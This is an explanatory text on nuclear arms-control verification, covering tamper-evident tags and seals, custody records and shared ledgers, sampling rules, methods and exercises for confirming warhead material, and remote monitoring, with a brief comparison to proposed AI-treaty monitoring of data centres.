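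A reflective-particle tag is a patch of clear acrylic containing flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral. The flakes settle at random angles, so different ones sparkle as the light moves. An inspector photographs the patch under light from several directions, and does so again on her next visit. A printed copy of one photograph would not sparkle in the same way. The tag is simple to apply, but the device that reads it is difficult to line up exactly the same way each time.

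Comparing the images can also be difficult. In the British experiments, people who compared patterns by eye did better than computers, which could make mistakes when the lighting changed. Image-recognition software has improved a great deal since 2012, so this result may no longer hold.

Some containers need no added tag because their own surfaces are distinctive. A laser can map the tiny pits and ridges in a piece of metal or a weld, and an inspector can compare the map with a later scan. Nobody can move these features to another container. However, rust, paint and knocks can change a surface, so the comparison must tolerate small differences without accepting a different object. In 2024 IAEA inspectors used a laser mapping system to verify casks of used fuel in Canada.

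Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, poses a particular identification problem because it travels between plants in large, reusable steel cylinders. Each cylinder has a serial number on a metal plate. Inspectors can compare the number with the shipping documents, then weigh the cylinder and measure the enrichment of the uranium inside. Laser scanners can also identify a cylinder from its surface, and a pattern in the steel is harder to copy or move than a plate. Once inspectors have verified the contents, they can seal the cylinder, as the IAEA describes.

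Electronic circuits made to the same design also differ slightly in properties such as electrical resistance, because no manufacturing process is exact. A physical unclonable function is a circuit that can be identified by these variations. The inspector records how the circuit responds to certain signals, then sends the same signals later and compares the responses. The same principle can be used to identify a computer chip.

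Sandia has built a prototype seal on this principle. Nextgov's *Physical security tech goes nuclear* (2015) describes it as a little larger than a credit card and suitable for a truck or cargo container. If someone tries to lift or slide it, its resistance changes, so the feature that identifies the seal also reveals tampering. "Unclonable" means that a second circuit with the same variations is difficult to manufacture, not that imitating the responses is mathematically impossible.

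### The custody record

The custody record has to connect each tag and seal to a particular measurement, place and time. A good record contains at least the following fields.

| Field | Why inspectors need it |
|---|---|
| Container number and image of its tag | To confirm that this is the same container |
| Contents, measured amount and measurement error | To compare with a later measurement |
| Seal number and reference image | To detect a replacement seal |
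| Date, time and place of each check or movement | To find gaps and impossible journeys |
| Names of the handler and any witness | To know whom to question |
| Reason for each movement or opening | To separate planned work from unexplained access |
| Result of each check | To know when the container was last in order |
| Hash of the previous entry | To detect a changed or deleted entry |

The handheld reader for the IAEA's new seal automatically records which inspector attached or checked the seal, and where and when. Staff previously managed this information by hand.

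Suppose a storage facility receives container 17 in March. An inspector compares its tag with the sender's record, measures 2.31 kg of plutonium, attaches seal A and photographs the seal. In September she finds the same tag and seal A intact, so she does not need to measure the plutonium again.

In November the operator sends the container to a laboratory across the site. The log shows that it left the store at 09:10 and arrived at 09:40. An inspector at the laboratory checks and removes seal A, watches the operator take a 10-gram sample, measures the remaining 2.30 kg and attaches seal B. When the container returns to the store, the record accounts for both the new seal and the missing 10 grams. The sample needs its own entry so that its 10 grams of plutonium remain in the accounts.

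If the log had shown an arrival at 15:40, the inspector would have asked what happened during the extra six hours. An intact seal A would have made an innocent delay more likely. If seal A had not matched its photograph, she would have had to measure the plutonium again. A new measurement would show what the container held at that point, but not where it had been or whether its contents had changed in the meantime.

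Transport is a weak point because inspectors cannot accompany every container. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers Sweden's planned underground repository for used fuel. About once a day for decades, staff would need to seal a cask before it left the packaging plant, then check and remove the seal at the repository. Sending IAEA inspectors each time would be a heavy burden, so the paper examines seals that the state's own operators could handle. This would save inspectors work but give the inspected party a role in checking itself. Tracking transport casks without an inspector present is still among the 17 most urgent needs in the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

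### Shared ledgers

A host that keeps the only custody record can alter old entries. A shared ledger makes this harder because several parties hold copies of the record. Each new block of entries includes a hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would break the later hashes, and the altered copy would no longer match the others.

Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, tested the idea with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. In March 2020 they launched SLAFKA, a prototype modelled on Finland's existing database of nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, one motive was to keep records unchanged far into the future as more used fuel goes into permanent disposal.

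The Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* demonstrates three kinds of transaction. One facility records that it has shipped a batch, another records that it has received it, and the regulator, which alone can mark the transaction as verified, does so after physically inspecting the material. The Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA* explains that a facility can see only the material it holds or is due to receive, while the regulator can see everything. *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) describes a related demonstration that extended the approach to two states and an international regulator.

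The clearest practical benefit is speed. Nuclear Engineering International's *Audits and the waste data trail* compares the ledger to a single continuous report of inventory changes, which operators and regulators can follow almost as they happen. If one plant ships 50 kg and the next records receiving 48 kg, the regulator can see the difference without waiting for separate reports.

A ledger, like a hash or a signature, cannot correct a false first entry. Every party would receive the same false figure, and the regulator's verification mark is only as reliable as the physical inspection behind it.

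If agencies of one government hold all the copies of the ledger, they could agree to rewrite it. A foreign inspector therefore needs her own copy, or at least regular hashes of the record. Hashes alone would give her much of the protection against altered entries with far less equipment, so the case for a full ledger is strongest where many facilities also need to share up-to-date information.

### How many containers to check

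Checking every tag and seal in a large store can take a long time, so inspectors may check a random sample. The rule for choosing its size is the same as for measuring containers:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose that 10 of 200 containers are false (d = 10, N = 200) and an inspector accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing all 10 (β = 0.05). Since 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, she must check 200 × (1 − 0.741), or about 52 containers.

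The rule comes from the chance that the sample misses a false container. If she checks 52 of 200, each container has a 74 per cent chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all ten false ones is about 0.74^10, or just under 5 per cent. This slightly overstates the risk, because each false container missed takes up one of the 148 unchecked places and leaves fewer for the rest. The exact figure is 4.5 per cent, and 51 checks would have been enough to keep the risk below 5 per cent.

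The inspector does not know how many containers are false, so she again works from the number a thief would need, which is ten if each holds 0.8 kg of plutonium. If only one of the 200 were false, she would have to check 190 to find it with the same confidence. If ten were false in a store of 2,000, she would have to check 518 to find at least one.

The calculation assumes that she chooses at random. The host must not be able to predict or influence her choice, so she should draw the numbers after it hands over its list. If the operator closes one aisle for repairs, her result does not apply to the containers in that aisle.

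It also assumes that her test detects every false container she checks. If the test detects a false container only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of missing all ten roughly doubles, to 10 per cent, and she must check 65 containers to bring it back to 5 per cent. If the host has tampered with the seals in a way her test cannot detect, she would find nothing even if she checked all 200.

### Guarding against defeated seals

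Researchers have defeated many seals in laboratory studies, including sophisticated ones, so an intact seal is strong evidence only if the host probably lacked the skill, time or access to defeat it. Developers sometimes design new seals in response to such findings. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, developed one to address a known weakness in certain optical seals, according to Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging*.

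Inspectors can make undetected tampering harder by combining different kinds of seals. If a host had a one-in-ten chance of defeating each of two seals unnoticed, and the chances were independent, it would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of defeating both. Two identical seals would add much less, because a method that worked on one would probably work on the other. One newer bolt for used-fuel casks combines a fibre-optic seal with one that inspectors identify by its ultrasonic echoes.

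The specialists in Dunn's exercise also concluded that one technique could compensate for the limits of another. However, the exercise assumed that the host would cooperate fully, so it did not test how well the combined techniques would withstand a determined cheat.

Surprise checks give a host less time to open a container and repair the damage. If inspectors always come in June, the host can plan to finish by May. Replacing seals helps for a similar reason. White and colleagues point out that the longer a seal stays in place, the longer an adversary has to plan an attack and take advantage of an opened container. Keeping the same seal design in use also gives adversaries more time to plan, and the metal cap seal has been in use for more than 45 years.

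Laboratory examination can reveal damage that an inspector would miss on site. The IAEA sends its metal seals back to Vienna for this examination, but inspectors can check the new seals with a handheld reader, so fewer need to be returned. The agency could keep some of the benefit of laboratory examination by returning a random selection of the new seals. A host that had tampered with a seal would then not know whether inspectors would only check it with the reader or send it to Vienna for a full examination.

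## Confirming that material came from a nuclear weapon

A state that promises to dismantle 100 warheads could keep them and hand over 100 containers of plutonium from an old store instead. Tagging and sealing those containers would not reveal the substitution. Inspectors need to confirm that the plutonium or highly enriched uranium came from a weapon, but the host will not let them look inside the weapon.

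The host has legal as well as military reasons to refuse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues explain that Britain takes this to mean that an inspection must not reveal anything about a weapon's design. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British planners also had to consider that design secrets could reach terrorists, so they wanted to withhold those secrets from inspectors of every nationality.

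### Radiation and documented history

The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2003) describes two ways to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead: measuring the radiation it emits and establishing its provenance. Inspectors could use them separately or together. To establish provenance, they might meet a submarine returning from patrol, tag one of its warheads and follow it to the building where technicians dismantle it. They could also examine records of the warhead's manufacture, service and transport.

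Radiation measurements show what an object contains today, but nothing in plutonium shows that it was once inside a warhead. A documented history can provide that evidence, but the host writes the records, and inspectors must keep custody of the object throughout. A submarine is a good place for that custody to begin because a navy that went on patrol with fake warheads would weaken its own deterrent.

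British scientists tried the first approach on their own weapons, including a Trident warhead still in service. Fairly simple instruments could detect the plutonium or uranium from outside a container, though often only within a few metres. More precise instruments sometimes also gave estimates of the mass, the mixture of isotopes and part of the geometry. The British paper warned that someone might be able to infer the weapon's design from such raw data.

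An American trial in 1967 showed how hard it is to recognise a warhead without this kind of detail. Inspectors watched the dismantling of 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. According to Anderson and colleagues, inspectors with the least access judged fewer than half correctly, whereas calling every object real would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Inspectors with the most access were right about 80 per cent of the time.

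The hosts in that trial also tried to cheat in 80 of the tests on the material that came out, and the inspectors noticed at most three attempts. Instruments have improved greatly since then, and the British programme believes it could now detect cheating much better. But when Anderson and colleagues reviewed the programme in 2012, it had not publicly discussed its work on evasion.

Even a detailed measurement can leave doubt about whether an object is a nuclear warhead. In 1989 American scientists placed a detector about 70 cm from the centre of a warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and recorded its gamma radiation for around 20 minutes. The Soviet hosts let them keep the full result, which showed both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Some people have nevertheless suggested that the object was not a warhead.

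### Attributes

An attribute is a property that both sides agree a weapon's material should have. For plutonium, an inspector might check whether the container holds any, whether there is more than an agreed mass, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1. The ratio has a limit because weapon designers want little plutonium-240.

A detector that sorts gamma rays by energy can measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, because each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A second instrument counts the bursts of neutrons that plutonium-240 releases as its atoms split spontaneously, and the rate of the bursts indicates the mass of plutonium-240. If the measurements give 0.15 kg of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, the container holds 0.15 / 0.06 = 2.5 kg of plutonium-239, or about 2.65 kg of the two isotopes together.

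The exact mass of plutonium in a warhead is usually secret, so the agreed minimum has to be well below it. This lets a dishonest host keep some of the plutonium. If each warhead held 4 kg and the minimum were 2 kg, the host could remove almost 2 kg from each and still pass. Over 100 warheads, that would total nearly 200 kg, or about 25 significant quantities.

Attributes also cannot prove that the material came from a weapon. A state may have plutonium that it made for weapons but never put into one, and this plutonium would pass all three tests. Inspectors could add tests for high explosives or for light elements like beryllium, which some warheads contain. Each added test makes a fake more expensive to build, but a host with plutonium, explosives and beryllium could still assemble an object that passed them all.

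Tests on real objects have also shown practical limits. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) reported on fifteen years of joint American and British work and found that no single technology had confirmed every attribute a state might declare. Highly enriched uranium is particularly hard to confirm because it emits few neutrons and shielding easily blocks its gamma rays. Inspectors can send neutrons into the container and measure the response, but radiation safety rules restrict this in weapons plants.

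### Information barriers

The instruments that measure attributes collect far more data than the host wants to share. An information barrier keeps the data inside the device and shows only an agreed answer. In a 2008 exercise in Britain, a physicist from an American weapons laboratory served as the barrier, looking at the measurements and telling the inspectors only what they were entitled to know.

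Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an electronic version. A gamma-ray detector feeds a small battery-powered unit, which shows a green light if it finds the declared material and a red light if not, then deletes the measurement. Two prototypes could recognise only cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium.

The partners later adapted the device to plutonium. In 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of several hundred grams, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples with known isotope ratios. By 2015, when Norway and the United Kingdom published *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, the device could confirm weapon-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The partners still regarded it as a research tool and were working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in a working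 facility.

A red light is hard for the inspector to interpret because it has several possible causes. The plutonium could have the wrong isotopes, there could be too little of it, or the device could be faulty. Measurement error will also produce some wrong results. Suppose the limit for the ratio is 0.1, a genuine item has a ratio of 0.095, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.005. About one measurement in six will then exceed the limit and turn the light red. The parties could raise the limit, but the device would then accept more plutonium that is not weapon-grade.

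### Templates

A template is a stored measurement of a trusted example. A device measures each new object, compares the result with the template, and reports only whether they match. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System does this with gamma rays. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, it is much faster than most attribute measurements, which makes it suitable for checking many identical items.

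British scientists tried the method on three pits, the components that contain a warhead's fissile material. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2004) reports that two pits of one type gave identical signatures, within the limits of the measurement, while the third, of another type, gave a different one. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The paper cautions that items of one type may vary slightly and that a match might not be conclusive on its own. An American government study had warned in 1997 that similar warheads, such as those for the Trident I and Trident II missiles, could be hard to tell apart.

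A more basic problem is that a template can't confirm the origin of the object it was made from. If the host supplies a fake as the first example and the inspectors accept it, other fakes of the same design will match the template and a real warhead will fail.

The designers of CIVET, an early American system, assumed that inspectors would take the template from a weapon already on its missile. The 1997 study suggested choosing a few objects from a group that the host had declared to be of one type. A computer would measure their radiation without showing the measurements to either side and, if the measurements were alike, store their average as the template. The two sides would then keep the template under a double lock that neither could open alone.

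Choosing the warheads at random makes this much harder to cheat. Suppose that 10 of 100 deployed warheads are fakes and an inspector picks three. The chance that all three are fakes is (10 × 9 × 8) / (100 × 99 × 98), or less than one in 1,300. There is a 27 per cent chance that she picks a mixture, in which case the three will not match and she will know that something is wrong. If all three are real, she has a good template. But if all 100 are identical fakes, the comparison will not reveal it. She then has to rely on the warheads' history and on the argument that no state would arm its missiles with fakes just to deceive her.

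Some measurements could provide evidence about that history. A warhead's plutonium slowly makes the metal around it radioactive, so the metal could in theory show how long the two have been together. British scientists showed that a plutonium component had this effect on a metal foil, but they had not used it to date a warhead. Decades of exposure would be hard to imitate in a freshly assembled fake.

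The 1997 study proposed marking each warhead in a similar way. Before dismantlement, inspectors would expose it to neutrons, splitting some atoms into products that decay at different rates. They could later measure the ratios between those products in the extracted material to determine when the exposure took place. A match would tie the material to one object, but inspectors would still need to know that the object had been a warhead.

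### Zero-knowledge comparison

An electronic information barrier holds secret data, which could leak. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret data. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which convince somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The method sends fast neutrons through the object towards a grid of detectors behind it. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they work without electronics. A genuine warhead blocks more neutrons in some places than in others, and this pattern would reveal its design. Before the test, the host therefore secretly loads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead should bring them all to the same total.

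For example, if that number is 1,000 for one detector and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons register there, the host should preload the detector with 700.

| Preloaded count | Object in front | Count added | Total the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Genuine warhead | 300 | 1,000 |
| 700 | Fake | 400 | 1,100 |
| 600, to hide the fake | Fake | 400 | 1,000 |
| 600, to hide the fake | Trusted example | 300 | 900 |

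With a genuine warhead, the inspector reads about 1,000 on every detector and learns nothing about the design. The third row shows how a host could cheat by preloading the detector to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the trusted example and which goes behind the object under test. A cheating host has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in one round, and a one-in-1,024 chance of escaping it in ten rounds with fresh detectors.

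The counts also vary by chance. For an average of 1,000, the typical variation is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, so a difference of 100 stands out fairly clearly. The host adds similar random variation to the preloaded counts. Otherwise, the inspector could repeat the test and use the spread of the totals to estimate how many neutrons had come through the warhead.

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico published an experiment that compared arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors distinguished matching arrangements from different ones without revealing how the cubes were arranged. The experiment demonstrated the physics on simple objects but did not test a warhead or any plutonium.

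The method has two further limits. If the host slightly misaligns a genuine warhead, the totals will differ, and the differences may reveal part of the design. The method is also a form of template matching, so it needs a trusted first example; otherwise, two matching fakes could pass the comparison and mislead the inspector. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) argued that the inspector needs confidence in the whole system, including that a relevant measurement took place.

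### The mock bomb in Norway

Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection in 2008 and 2009, swapping roles partly to avoid spreading weapon secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state with ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons that had agreed to watch Torland dismantle one of the bombs. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011) describes the Odin as a mock-up of a 30-kiloton plutonium bomb with cobalt-60 in place of the plutonium.

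The inspectors first visited the site in December 2008 to learn its layout and agree on procedures. When they returned in June 2009, they searched the dismantlement area for hidden radioactive material and sealed possible exits. The hosts then took the bomb apart over several days. At agreed stages, the hosts presented the radioactive part in a new sealed container, and the inspectors checked it with the information barrier. The inspectors also checked that every other container leaving the area held no radioactive material. Finally, they followed the radioactive part to a monitored store.

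The barrier showed green all four times, and the inspectors reported an unbroken chain of custody. They also recorded weaknesses that a dishonest host could have used. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the team could not seal the vehicles to its satisfaction. Nobody could seal the tools because the hosts needed them, and some were under covers that could have hidden a shielded container. Host security also had gaps. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered escorts, and some inspectors were able to take measurements unsupervised.

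Despite this, both teams said they were highly confident that they had met their obligations. The inspectors were confident about how the declared objects had moved through the building, but none of their methods could confirm that the first object was an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem". The hosts had provided a censored history of the bomb with serial numbers, dates and signatures, and had let a few inspectors see its outer casing. The two governments concluded that such documents have limited value unless inspectors can link them to measurements and other evidence.

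In December 2010 the partners tried a less friendly version at a British weapons site, with Britain playing Torland and Norway playing Luvania. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. The hosts withheld building plans and limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The inspectors had not realised that the 75 minutes included changing into protective clothing.

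To guard against doctored equipment, the inspectors chose two sets of seals at random from the host's supply. They took one away for destructive testing and were meant to keep the other in sight until the host applied it. But custody broke this time, because both sides lost sight of those seals at points along the way, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*. A host could have used such a moment to substitute seals it knew how to open.

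The inspectors completed their tasks in 2010 but had little confidence in the results. The Initiative saw this as evidence that a cooperative host makes inspection easier and raises confidence. That is plausible, although the two exercises also differed in their sites, teams and tasks. If a cooperative host does raise confidence, the high confidence in 2009 is a concern, because a host that intends to cheat also has reason to be friendly. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom warned that inspectors may mistake their trust in the host for confidence in the process.

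### Real fissile material at Burghfield

The United States and Britain ran a more realistic exercise in 2010 and 2011. Under a 1958 agreement they can share classified information about nuclear weapons, so a failed information barrier would not have caused an illegal leak. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the Americans played the monitoring state, "Tachonia", and the British played the host, "Avalonia".

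The teams spent about 18 months negotiating an agreement, the equipment and the procedures. In November 2011 the Americans visited the British weapons plant at Burghfield to watch the dismantling of a detailed mock-up, which contained real fissile material and simulated explosives.

For research purposes, the two governments count a warhead as dismantled once its fissile material and its high explosives are in separate containers. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that there is some fissile material in the container meant for it. It is harder to confirm that there is none in the explosives container, because shielding can hide it. It is hardest to confirm that all of the warhead's fissile material is in the correct container. Instruments cannot yet do this reliably, so inspectors may have to search everywhere else the material could have gone.

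The teams therefore tried to limit the space they had to check by surrounding the work area with cameras, seals, panels that would show tampering, and radiation detectors at the exits. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (2014) concluded that this arrangement was effective overall but that the individual technologies needed more development.

A disagreement over equipment checks damaged the hosts' confidence, according to Hauck and Russell, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The monitors had not expected to explain why they wanted particular checks or rejected a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, because a badly handled check could make an honest state appear to have broken the treaty. The monitors found the hosts' questions controlling, and when they refused to answer, the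 hosts began to doubt that the monitors wanted to cooperate.

The exercise tested custody under realistic conditions, but it could not show whether inspectors would recognise a real warhead, because both teams knew the object was a mock-up. Later measurements on the same mock-up showed that one device's estimate of the minimum plutonium mass depended crucially on assumptions about the object. An inspector who cannot look inside may be unable to check those assumptions.

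Dunn reports that participants in a later multinational exercise, which involved more countries, thought available technologies and procedures should make monitored dismantlement possible, although tough challenges remained. Four programmes involving real American and Russian weapon material show how much access governments have been willing to grant.

### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to work out how the agency could monitor material that the two countries no longer needed for defence. Some of this material would still be in secret shapes, so the initiative's experts planned to use an information barrier. The three plutonium attributes described earlier, including the isotope ratio of 0.1 or less, come from this work. The experts also built and demonstrated a prototype that combined gamma-ray and neutron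 measurements.

They also planned inspections to follow the first check. IAEA inspectors would watch containers enter the measuring system, read the tags, confirm the seals and see whether each container passed. Once a year, they would enter the plant that converted the material into unclassified forms, to make sure that no warhead components had piled up there and that there were no undeclared openings. The experts designed the sampling plan for the stores to detect the loss of about 1 per cent of the stock, or ten containers in a store of 1,000. Under the sampling rule for containers, an inspector who accepted a 5 per cent chance of missing that loss would have to check about 260.

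The system would have confirmed that plutonium was weapon-grade, but not that it came from a warhead. The inspectors' custody would have begun only when the host presented a container, possibly years after any dismantling.

The initiative ended in September 2002 after nearly 200 meetings. Anderson and colleagues note that the American and Russian governments decided to call it a success. It had solved much of the technical problem, but neither government signed the verification agreement the experts had drafted, so the IAEA never used the system on their stocks.

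### The Mayak storage facility

The United States helped pay for a large, secure storage facility at Mayak in the southern Urals, where Russia would keep material from dismantled weapons. It opened in 2003 and received its first plutonium in 2006. American officials had the right to audit how Russia used the aid, and they also wanted to measure the contents to confirm that the material had come from weapons.

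Russia planned to recast the plutonium into simple shapes before storing it. This would keep its warhead designs secret and make the containers easier to inspect, but it would also destroy much of the physical evidence of where the plutonium came from. To confirm that the plutonium came from weapons, American inspectors would have needed access before it was recast.

Russia was unwilling to open that stage. The two governments negotiated for years over measurements at the store but do not appear to have reached an agreement. The United States could therefore be fairly sure that it had helped build a secure building, but it knew much less about the history of the plutonium inside.

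### The uranium purchase, 1993–2013

Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons stockpile and sold the product to the United States as reactor fuel. The agreement gave American monitors access to the Russian plants that processed the uranium. The monitors could measure the enrichment of material in closed containers and watch workers turn metal into oxide. They also monitored the dilution, partly with instruments that measured the flow and enrichment of the uranium in the pipes.

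Monitors could therefore confirm that weapon-grade uranium had entered the process and that reactor fuel had come out, but not that the uranium had come from warheads, because Russia did not let them into the plants where it took warheads apart. Officials often said that the programme had eliminated the equivalent of 20,000 warheads. That figure comes from dividing 500 tonnes of uranium by 25 kg per warhead, not from a count of warheads by monitors.

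This gap mattered less than it would under a treaty to reduce warheads. Once Russia had diluted the uranium, nobody could use it in a weapon without enriching it again, whether or not it had ever been in one. Both sides also had a commercial reason to continue the purchases. The purchases ended in 2013 because Russia had delivered the full amount.

### The plutonium disposition agreement

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, equal to 4,250 significant quantities. An amended version of the agreement, which entered into force in 2011, provided for the two countries to monitor each other's disposal and for the IAEA to verify it.

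To protect secrets, the agreement let a country mix a small amount of other plutonium into its weapons plutonium to disguise the exact isotope ratio. Inspectors could have followed the mixture through disposal but could not have compared it with a particular type of warhead. As with the uranium purchase, they would have had to accept the host's declaration that the material came from its weapons programme.

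The two countries then disagreed about how to dispose of the plutonium. Both had planned to use it as reactor fuel, which changes the mixture of isotopes and makes the plutonium less suitable for weapons. The United States decided that this was too expensive and proposed to dilute its share with other substances and bury it. Russia objected that dilution would not change the mixture of isotopes, so the United States could recover weapon-grade plutonium later.

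President Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, before inspections under it had begun. He cited American sanctions and military deployments as well as the disposal dispute. Russia's parliament voted to withdraw in October 2025, and Putin signed the withdrawal into law on 27 October.

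## Remote monitoring and equipment that both sides can trust

The IAEA carries out an average of two or three verification activities a year at each site, so most monitored sites have no inspector present on most days. For the rest of the year, its inspectors depend on instruments in buildings that the host controls.

### Reviewing the record

An unattended monitoring system combines several instruments because each one misses something. A camera can photograph a room but not the inside of a container. A radiation monitor can detect plutonium passing through a doorway but can't identify who is carrying it. Door sensors and electronic seals record exact times but not what happened. Each instrument can number, timestamp and sign its records, using a private key stored inside a sealed case. It keeps the data on site and, if the host agrees, also sends encrypted copies to the inspectors' headquarters.

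With remote transmission, inspectors can notice a fault within hours instead of at their next visit. But a thief could use the same data to learn when material moves. In the British-Norwegian exercise of 2010, the hosts withheld their transport timetable for security reasons, according to NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012). In the 2009 exercise, the plan allowed cameras to film only what the host considered harmless, such as ceilings and exits that nobody was supposed to use. Inspectors could still use this footage to confirm that nobody had gone in or out that way overnight.

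Inspectors compare the instruments' records with the movements the operator has declared. For example, the operator of a plutonium store might declare a single transfer, of container 17, on Tuesday morning.

| Time | Door | Camera | Radiation monitor | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:12–09:17 | Open | Two workers wheel out a container | Four times the normal level | Transfer of container 17 |
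| Wednesday 02:40–02:44 | Open | One person enters with a torch | Normal | Nothing |

Tuesday's records match the declaration. On Wednesday somebody opened the door, although the operator had declared no transfer. This mismatch shows that the declaration left out an event, but not that anyone took plutonium. The normal radiation reading makes a theft less likely, but shielding can hide plutonium. The inspector would ask for an explanation and check the seals on the containers at her next visit. If the operator says a guard was responding to a smoke alarm, she can compare this with the alarm's log.

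A camera that takes one picture every ten minutes has a 40 per cent chance of capturing a four-minute visit, and a host who knows the schedule can avoid being photographed at all. Inspectors can randomise the timing or have a door sensor trigger the camera. For heavy objects, they can make the interval between pictures shorter than the time needed to remove one.

Continuous monitoring also creates many chances for false alarms. A radiation monitor that takes a reading every minute takes 525,600 a year. If the readings follow a normal distribution and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations above the average, random variation alone will set it off about 700 times a year. At five standard deviations, this will happen about once in seven years, but the monitor will be more likely to miss a small or well-shielded piece of plutonium.

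### Gaps in the data

If a camera stops recording for six hours, the inspector cannot use it to rule out that someone moved something during that time, though the gap does not show that anyone did. The gap adds little doubt if the door sensor recorded no opening and every seal is intact. But if a power cut stopped all the instruments, the inspector may need to check the seals and measure some of the containers again.

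Numbering a camera's records can help show whether a gap came from a loss of power or a deletion. Suppose the camera takes a picture every ten minutes and record 4,100 is from 23:50. If the camera then lost power until 06:00, the next record will be number 4,101. If it kept working and somebody deleted the night's pictures, the next surviving record will be 4,137. The deletion is more suspicious, although a host can also cause a power cut.

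Iran removed some of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran in a letter that without declarations and access it would not be able to conclude that no declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). This carefully worded warning is a much weaker claim than an accusation of diversion.

### Watching the exits at Votkinsk

American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory but had no right to go inside. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile, which the plant had assembled, but not the SS-25, which it still made. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. One measurable difference was that the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

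Negotiators chose to monitor the exits because access to the assembly halls would have exposed the production of some of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles. Inspectors watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look inside its open canister.

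These eight inspections would have been a weak test by themselves. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and one had been an SS-20, inspectors choosing eight at random would have had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten had been SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 67 per cent. Inspectors could also scan every missile, which made the arrangement stronger.

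The scanner, an X-ray system called CargoScan, also caused the most serious dispute at the site. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures, its operating rules and the storage of its data on magnetic tape. In March, while the argument continued, they sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The US secretary of state protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out a solution. It met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the agreed rules, and CargoScan was running by the end of the month.

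Monitoring the exits revealed little about the factory, but it could not detect SS-20s assembled somewhere else. The right to monitor also ended in 2001. The treaty itself remained in force until the United States' withdrawal ended it in August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*.

The IAEA could not copy this arrangement at every site, because stationing thirty inspectors at each of its roughly 1,300 sites, as at Votkinsk, would take about 39,000 people. It also has to look for much smaller objects. A significant quantity of plutonium metal takes up less than half a litre, so an inspector could not rule out a theft by measuring vehicles. The agency therefore places instruments inside plants, close to the material, and sends people less often. However, somebody may review a suspicious image long after the event, whereas inspectors at Votkinsk could examine a railcar before it left.

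Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for an AI treaty, with continuous monitoring as the main method and visits when the data look abnormal. Some proposals for data centres also resemble the arrangement at Votkinsk, because they would monitor the cables leaving the building instead of every chip inside.

### Authentication and certification

The inspector fears that a monitoring device will give false results, perhaps when the host operates a hidden switch, while the host fears that it will record or transmit secrets. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, uses the standard terms for the checks that address these fears. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the device is genuine and its data are correct, and certification gives the host confidence that the device is safe to use and reveals only what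 the parties agreed.

Both sides have to confirm that the device does what they agreed and nothing else. Confirming that it does nothing else is much harder. Suppose a chip works correctly unless it receives one particular 64-bit code. An engineer trying a billion codes a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

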